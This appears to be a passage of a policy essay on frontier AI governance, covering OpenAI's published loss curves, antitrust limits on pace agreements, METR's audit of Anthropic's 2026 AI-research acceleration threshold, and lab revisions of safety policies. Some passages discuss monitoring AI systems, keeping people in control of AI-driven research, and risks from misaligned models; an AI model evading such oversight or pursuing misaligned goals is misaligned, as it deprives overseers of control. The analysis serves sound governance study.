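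Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. OpenAI did not publish the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would have liked to see. That graph would have shown how efficiently OpenAI turns compute into intelligence, which is probably more useful to a rival than the loss alone.

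Private test sets also protect the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own code, so neither can tell from the published losses which of them is ahead. A common limit wouldn't work with such figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss on each token. A simple per-token limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than equally capable OpenAI models. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a detailed proposal and that adjusting for this would be easy.

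Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set without much trouble. The difficulty is commercial, because if every lab ran the same test, the results would show exactly who leads and by how much. The third party could avoid this by keeping the scores confidential and announcing only whether each model was above or below the limit. The public would then know less about each company than it does from the curves labs publish voluntarily, but the limit would be enforceable.

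A shared test would also give a lab conflicting incentives. It would want a low loss when raising money or recruiting researchers, and a high one when near the limit. These pressures would partly cancel out if investors and safety officials saw the same result, but not if the lab could quote investors a low loss measured on its own code while submitting a higher one to the third party.

For now, the voluntary disclosures depend on goodwill. OpenAI published its figures when they showed rapid progress, but nothing obliges it to publish the next ones if loss stops falling or falls fast enough to alarm people. Nathan Calvin, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that similar figures for Anthropic were already in the redacted parts of METR's audit, though he has no inside knowledge.

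### The lag between internal use and release

OpenAI's graph includes a model the company has not released. Unreleased models already do useful work inside labs. For someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, the date a lab's staff start using a model matters more than the date customers do. Anthropic's April disclosure of the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview showed how much an outsider could miss by watching only public models.

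The same lag makes outside forecasts outdated, and the error grows when progress speeds up. Suppose a lab always uses a model internally for six months before releasing it. At the old rate of progress in OpenAI's data, the public model's loss would be 0.011 higher than the internal model's. At the new rate, it would be 0.078 higher, which equals three and a half years of progress at the old rate.

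A shorter lag between training and release could also have contributed to the break, but it can't explain much of it. METR plotted loss against release date, so loss would seem to fall faster if OpenAI started releasing models sooner after training them. At the newer rate, however, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate. No plausible change in release schedules could account for that large a difference.

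Disclosure laws cover this period unevenly. California requires a public report on a model only when the developer is about to make it available to others. Until then, the state relies on the confidential summaries of internal risk and on incident reports, which must include whether internal use was involved, as Goodwin notes. A developer that chooses to submit its summaries infrequently could use a model for some time before the state learned of it.

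On paper, the European code covers more of the period. It requires companies to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, including during development, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The forecast of the next risk tier is especially useful here because it estimates when the company will have the model. An official with that estimate could ask about a model before anyone outside the company had seen it.

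Some people want to lengthen the lag before deployment. Stein-Perlman ranks required delays second among ways to slow AI down, after limits on compute. Larsen and colleagues warn that a lab could accumulate several stronger models during such a delay and put them all to use when the rule ends. A delay on public release alone would do little to slow AI research, because the lab's own staff could still use the models.

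### Antitrust and agreements on pace

A promise among rivals not to build better models could also be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors can break it by agreeing to limit quality as well as by fixing prices. An agreement not to push loss below a shared limit would restrict quality fairly directly, since customers pay for more capable models.

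A lab that defended common limits by saying that racing is dangerous would be making an argument similar to one the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A professional body had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

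The labs would have a stronger legal case if the limit worked like a product standard. Companies often agree on safety standards, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A rule that no one may use a model until they can monitor it sets a condition for safe use that any lab could meet, while a rule that everyone stops at 0.70 for a fixed time looks more like an agreement to limit output. Pachocki's proposal has features of both, so the choice of milestone would matter legally as well as technically.

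Kaplan described the proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, which lowers the antitrust risk because a company can normally limit its own products without breaking the Sherman Act. But if each lab announces that it will stop only if the others do, and they then all stop, a court could treat the announcements as evidence of an agreement. Independent promises avoid that problem but leave each lab free to drop its limit as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

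Sharing information also carries an antitrust risk, which is greater when competitors privately exchange current or future plans than when they publish old results that customers can read too. The two loss curves are mostly old, published results. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately exchanged forecasts of their next models' loss, safety staff could prepare better, but each company would also learn when to expect the other's next product. The people who received the forecasts would need to be separate from those who plan launches and prices.

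Government backing would help only in certain forms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the discussion of loss to the White House Accord, under which labs agreed to develop safety standards. But under *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), informal encouragement from officials doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. The law does broadly protect rivals who jointly ask lawmakers for a rule, even one that would limit competition between them. So labs could lobby together for a legal limit on loss with much less risk than by agreeing on the same limit themselves.

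The EU's code lets companies base their estimates partly on surveys and combined forecasts that they produce with other providers. If each lab sent its dates to an independent body and got back only the combined distribution, a safety team could see whether its own estimate was unusually late without any lab learning another's launch schedule. With only a few leading labs, the body would have to be careful about how much detail it returned, because a company that knows its own date can work out a good deal about the others' dates from an average.

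## An outside audit: Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic estimated how much faster its models were improving than they used to. The estimate reached Anthropic's safety staff, who had to decide whether the company had crossed a capability threshold; METR, an outside evaluator that was checking their judgement; and people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares, who wanted to know whether the company would stay ahead of its rivals. The estimate was so close to the threshold that a small change in method or wording could put it on either side.

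### Two meanings of doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if it has a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in two years at a baseline rate.

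*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists the conditions attached to the doubling. Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to its research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

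Anthropic has changed this definition several times. In October 2024 the baseline was the average growth in effective compute from early 2018 to early 2024. Version 3.0 kept those years but referred to AI progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from 2 April, clarified that this means progress in AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. The current baseline is a company's fastest sustained progress, which is probably harder to double because it is faster than the average. If an index had risen by 10 points a year on average and 14 in its best stretch, doubling the average would take 20 points a year and doubling the best stretch would take 28.

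Progress and productivity differ much more than the words suggest. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference with a simple model. Suppose training compute and better methods each supplied half of past growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

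Improving methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work nine times as fast to triple that rate. Cotra estimates that tripling it takes a speedup of four to nine times, and she thinks the figure may now be around ten because new ideas get harder to find. In the square-root model, doubling researchers' productivity would make methods improve 41% faster and speed up overall progress by 21%.

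Anthropic may therefore have met one definition of "doubling" well before the other. In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa concluded from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed. But even a doubling of output would have left Anthropic far short of the threshold as the company now defines it.

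### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of 15 July. The company rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations as "low", up from "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and said it did not plan to release it.

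| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position on the threshold |
|---|---|
| August | AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | Its newly released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
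| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August position in the table comes from the public version of the risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises. That version showed which side of the threshold Anthropic thought it was on, but not how close it was. METR also received a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

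The October and November statements, apart from the one about Mythos 5.2, come from Anthropic's prospectus and its two amendments. The 2 November amendment also contained the compute total of almost $900 billion that Rijo reported, so investors could read in one document about both Anthropic's planned spending and the danger of succeeding too quickly.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates the safety passage at length. Anthropic based the word "imminently" on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and maintained that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It did not plan to let Claude design and build frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of that work.

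Eight days later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced the warning with the company's determination that it had met the threshold. The amendment also dropped the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed the company's safety publications but not its share sale could have missed the change.

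The determination is consistent with the assessment of Mythos 5.2 from the day before. Anthropic assessed one finished model on 9 November and its whole research programme, including unfinished models, on 10 November. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, so outsiders cannot later tell whether the forecast was right.

### METR's access

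METR had already found problems with Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR recommended using more leading indicators, which are signs that change early.

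METR's staff worked at Anthropic on the new assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over that period. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

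*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement that the team also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. Brinsa notes that METR learned when most employees got access to each model, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR could not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to, so it had to trust that Anthropic's records of their scores were correct. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

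### The range of answers

METR's main statistical evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

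| AECI growth compared with the earlier rate | How METR obtained it |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Main analysis |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for the main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range across other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers included |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. It accounts for errors in the models' scores, but not for the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not choose between them by fit. At 1.1 Anthropic would have barely accelerated, and at 2.9 it would have been far past the threshold.

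METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure was lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make a comparison that includes them less informative about Anthropic.

Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's best earlier pace was 20% above METR's baseline, growth at 1.9 times the baseline would be only about 1.6 times that best pace. METR's headline figure alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the company met its own definition.

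Unreleased models, however, made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could think Mythos had brought a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup had also been rising. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at no less than 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7.

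After seeing all the evidence, including but not limited to AECI, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because a model can get much better at problems with clear answers without improving as quickly at choosing which problem to work on.

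### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause.

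An 80% share seems to satisfy the policy's requirement that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, but the policy's baselines leave some room for dispute. If progress is twice its historical rate and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the historical rate. The actual pace is therefore only about 1.7 times what Anthropic would have managed without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). If Anthropic treated extra hiring as part of what it would have expected anyway, it could use METR's central figures to argue that it was still below the threshold.

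In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to the tenfold figure that Cotra derived from her model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be partly luck, since a slightly different assumption about the importance of experiments would change Cotra's figure a great deal. One employee said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them.

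### Whether Anthropic had crossed by July

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report separately. METR agreed that the models as of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These views are compatible because a company's models can be improving at a dangerous rate before any of them is dangerous.

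METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 using a leading indicator in the private report. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thought in November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

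With so much uncertainty, 1.97 is hardly different from 2. If the errors in METR's main AECI estimate are roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, its interval implies about a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. With an estimate of 1.97 and similar uncertainty, Anthropic could honestly have said it was more likely than not below the threshold, but there would still have been about a 46% chance that it was above.

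The word "expect" makes the decision harder still, because it doesn't specify a probability and someone might use it for anything more likely than not. Under the quantile rule, a safety team that considers late safeguards nine times as bad as early ones should start work once the chance reaches 10%. By that standard, the private report's figures would have justified acting in August.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

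METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

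The redactions covered the forecasts for future models, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. An outsider would most need these parts to check the determination of 10 November. AECI describes existing models, but Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from later ones.

METR wrote that the result left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other experts see where they disagreed with METR and whether the conclusion depended on one doubtful assumption, but given this uncertainty it would not have produced a clear answer.

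Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. This is reasonable, since describing a successful training method could both end Anthropic's lead and speed up the research that its safety policy is meant to cover. But it means the company will hide more evidence as AI contributes more to its research. McCandlish is also one of the controlling co-founders, so he has both commercial and safety reasons to support a redaction, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

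Anthropic could have disclosed more without revealing its methods. For example, METR could have published the probability Anthropic's forecasters gave to exceeding a factor of 2, or a range for the next model's AECI score. Rivals would learn something about the company's progress from either number, but very little about how to copy it.

### Four explanations for the change

Anthropic's public position moved from "not yet by a factor of 2" to "met" in about three months. One possible explanation is that the company shaded its August estimate downward. The estimate fell just below the threshold, as a shaded estimate would be expected to. The public version also left out the admission that a factor above 2 was plausible, though including it would have revealed no trade secret. A high figure would also have been awkward for the company. When METR published its findings, ABC News' *Anthropic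 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted them with Amodei's appeals for slower progress.

But Anthropic gave METR the private version, including the admission, and allowed it to publish the figure of 1.97. A company trying to hide a crossing would be unlikely to have done either. Anthropic's private central estimate was also below 2. The August wording is better evidence of selective presentation than of a false estimate.

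The November determination is harder to explain by a wish to stay below the threshold. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic now had an incentive to estimate high. It was selling about 801 million new shares, so each extra dollar on the share price would raise roughly $800 million before fees, and investors might pay more for a company whose AI was speeding up its own research. IT之家 mentions sceptics who regard such statements in a prospectus as promotion. This is possible, but we can't tell from the estimates alone whether Anthropic raised them to attract investors or lowered them to avoid the cost of safeguards, since one motive or the other could explain any estimate.

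Honest uncertainty explains the numbers with fewer assumptions. If the chance of being above 2 was a little under half in August, a few strong results from a new model could easily have pushed it above half by November. The company's answer would then have changed because of a fairly small shift in its estimate. But this does not explain why the public and private versions differed in August, since people who are honestly unsure can say so.

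Lagging indicators probably also contributed. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. New models then gain an extra point on the old trend each month. If analysts need a 5-point gap before they trust the change, they have to wait five months for models that show it, and the research behind those models was done even earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

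Using an average adds to the delay in detecting a doubling. If the pace rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate between October 2025 and October 2026, it would average 1.9 over the year, the same as METR's main estimate. Anthropic would have been well past a doubling by the end of the year, with the average still below 2. The rise in AI's share of the acceleration makes this pattern plausible, and it would mean that the July and November judgements could both be right.

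Buyers in a share sale can sue over important omissions, and this legal pressure best explains when and where Anthropic made the disclosure. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, so it must have seen the text before publication on 5 November. Once it knew that METR was about to report a pace around twice the old one, a prospectus with only a general warning would have looked incomplete. Anthropic added "may imminently meet" three days before METR published, and it announced the determination five days afterwards.

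Securities law could have made Anthropic disclose a judgement it had already reached, but it gave the company no reason to reach a false one. The episode suggests that people who can sue a lab can get a clearer statement from it than readers of its voluntary safety reports can. This is only one case, however, and a lab that is not selling shares to the public does not face the same pressure.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

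Dated probabilities would be the most useful evidence. If Anthropic's forecasters put the chance of a factor above 2 at 45% in August and 60% in November, the company's statements changed with its forecast. If they put it at 60% on both dates, the statement changed for some other reason. Drafts of the August report could show whether researchers, lawyers or executives removed the sentence about exceeding 2, and why.

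METR or another evaluator could also test the role of slow indicators by applying one method to only the data available on each of three dates, 15 July, 26 October and 10 November. A steady rise would support Anthropic's account. If the result stayed the same until the company changed the method or the baseline, shading would become more likely. The evaluator would need to choose the method before seeing the results, because the available choices produce results from 1.1 to 2.9.

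The best evidence for the legal explanation would be correspondence with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its staff normally comment on a new registration statement, and the agency later publishes their letters and the company's replies. If the staff asked about the acceleration threshold, that would help explain why Anthropic revised the passage twice in 15 days.

The forecasts for future models matter most for the question of double use. An evaluator could keep a sealed copy of these forecasts to compare with each model when it arrives, and could also compare them with the forecast behind the company's compute orders. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators might see how a forecast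 changes between a researcher's first draft and the prospectus, which a visiting team would struggle to reconstruct.

### What the company had to do next

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, but Zinner describes plans that the policy attaches to it. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The purpose is to keep people informed as Claude does more of the research, since the company warned in its prospectus that it might lose sight of some processes.

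Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, which would include studying the models' internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Its own testers are meant to become better at defeating its products' safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. The company is to describe its progress in risk reports, which outside reviewers will examine.

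These plans could require a lot of work, but Anthropic keeps them separate from its stronger recommendations for the whole industry, of which it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Because its obligations are light, Anthropic also had less reason to shade its assessment to hide a crossing than it would have had if the policy required a halt. Its willingness to announce a crossing is therefore weak evidence of what a lab would do under a stricter rule.

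In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of the determination and promised further reports. It still listed Version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December, so it had not yet made the change it had been considering to keep people in control of frontier development.

Anthropic did go beyond the plans Zinner describes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but said that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Because the pause covers only general release, it need not slow the research inside Anthropic that the acceleration threshold measures.

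## The record of decisions: whether commercial value moves thresholds

A lab about to cross a capability threshold can report the crossing, as Anthropic did in November. It can also move the threshold or reduce what it must do after crossing. All twelve safety policies that METR compared allow revisions, as they should in a field that changes this quickly, so a revision isn't suspicious in itself.

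Commercial value distorts a threshold if a company relaxes the threshold, or the safeguards attached to it, because a valuable model is about to reach it. A revision is honest if the company makes it because of something it has learned, and would make the same change for a model it had no plans to sell.

### Tests for distortion

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check when it changed a threshold, whether the change relaxed or tightened the rule, what reason it gave, and whether it revises unprofitable thresholds as readily as others.

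People learn most about a safeguard when they try to build it, and they build it when a model is getting close to launch. Honest revisions will therefore often come just before an important launch, even though the timing looks bad.

Experience should sometimes show that a rule is too loose, so an honest company should tighten some rules as well as relax others. The best reasons for changing a rule rest on evidence the company didn't have when it wrote the rule, such as the discovery that its tests were uninformative. Fast-moving competitors are a weaker reason, because they were usually moving fast when the company wrote the rule.

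Comparing these thresholds with ones for abilities that have no commercial value is like comparing German banks' loans, where estimates were too low only when they affected capital. If a company often rewrites its rules on abilities nobody would pay for, a change to its rule on automated research is less remarkable. However, companies have few such rules and seldom explain the changes.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, a week before it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that timing isn't enough to show that commercial value drove the revision. Anthropic described its own failures and gave specific reasons for the changes, and it didn't think the new model needed stronger safeguards. It reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the elicitation.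 It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer that the old policy required, which had to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions.

### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to stop thieves from copying its weights. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves the security safeguards had to stop. Before then, the standard had explicitly excluded only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to systems that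 process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that theft was not a large part of the risk from amateurs making weapons, and that the danger from a model able to do a junior researcher's job didn't depend on theft. These arguments are not very convincing. ASL-3 had to protect models until they were capable enough to need the next level, and by then they would be much more valuable to steal. Criminals can also take over an employee's account, so a lab that can't stop its own staff from stealing a model may not be able to stop criminals who do this. How much the change mattered depends on how many employees had the relevant access, which outsiders don't know.

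The date was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026. If the dates had been random, there would have been about a 6% chance that at least one fell in the eight days before this launch. But preparing to meet the standard could also have revealed disagreements about what it meant.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's next rewrite of the policy, describes this disagreement in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views. Some people thought ASL-3 required the weights to be safe even from sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, and others thought it didn't. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time the company had. He thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which were one of its main new security measures.

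If he is right, Anthropic settled a real ambiguity by choosing the reading it could meet by the launch. It had learned something about what was feasible, but apparently nothing new about the danger. This looks like a mild case of distortion, because a company that thought the stricter reading was necessary would have had to restrict or delay Opus 4.

The launch also came before Anthropic had met a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4. The policy did specify abilities that would require ASL-4, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 for them. But the policy left the safeguards largely undefined, so nobody outside the company could estimate what crossing the next threshold would cost it.

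### What Anthropic stopped promising to do alone

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its older policy implied that it would pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this and moved the most demanding safeguards to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but now only recommends protecting model weights from state-level attackers.

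On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It acknowledged that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement, but kept a higher threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

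Opus 4.6 can't have been the original cause, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Anthropic had also already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. A forecast seems to have caused the rewrite. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the matching safeguards by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. The forecast gave Anthropic early warning, as a safety forecast should, and the company responded by changing its commitments.

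Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: government action had been slow, one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone, and the evidence about danger was ambiguous. The last reason is the best evidence that the rewrite reflected learning. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. By the time such a study ended, stronger models were available.

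Competition was also a reason. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitments, so this pressure was not new to the company. The argument could still be right, since a careful lab that stops may let a careless one take the lead.

Karnofsky also says that declaring a model had crossed one of the old thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account supports the change he wanted, which is a reason for some caution, but it is an unusually direct description of the incentive to understate capabilities.

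The theory of shading suggests that harsher consequences make this problem worse. In the earlier example with a 20% trigger, quadrupling the fixed benefit of staying under the trigger would double the range of beliefs that forecasters misreport, from 20–30% to 20–40%. Lighter consequences should therefore produce more honest assessments, and Anthropic's November announcement fits this. But an honest assessment that obliges a company to do little gives less protection than Anthropic's old policy seemed to offer.

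GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that it would ever pause. They also think that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and used its existing exception, the company would have had an incentive to argue that each new model added little risk, even when it added a lot.

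The other tests give mixed results. Anthropic tightened its policy in March 2025 by adding a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Version 3.0 of the policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons, and in May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has therefore made changes even for abilities that have little market. Version 3.0 also removed the references to cyber operations, less than two months before Anthropic revealed how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software vulnerabilities. Cyber had never been a formal threshold, though, and Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from general release.

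### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their safeguards depend more on what other companies do.

| Policy | When the company may do less |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
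| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to its exception. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

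The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it. The last condition, that safeguards stay "more protective", is weaker than it sounds because one careless company could lower the standard for the whole industry. Suppose most labs' safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 2. If "more protective" means better than the careless lab, each of the others could drop to 3 and still meet the condition. Each could also argue truthfully that its own adjustment added little risk because a dangerous model was already available.

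Goldman and Kahn collected critics' reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought competitive pressure really governed its decisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but was glad it had updated the framework at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

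The timing partly supports the critics. OpenAI had recently found that its Deep Research tool, without safeguards, was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Under the first framework, OpenAI would not release a model above "medium" risk, while the second lets it release a model with "High" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger. The old rating also took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it seems. The Decoder notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

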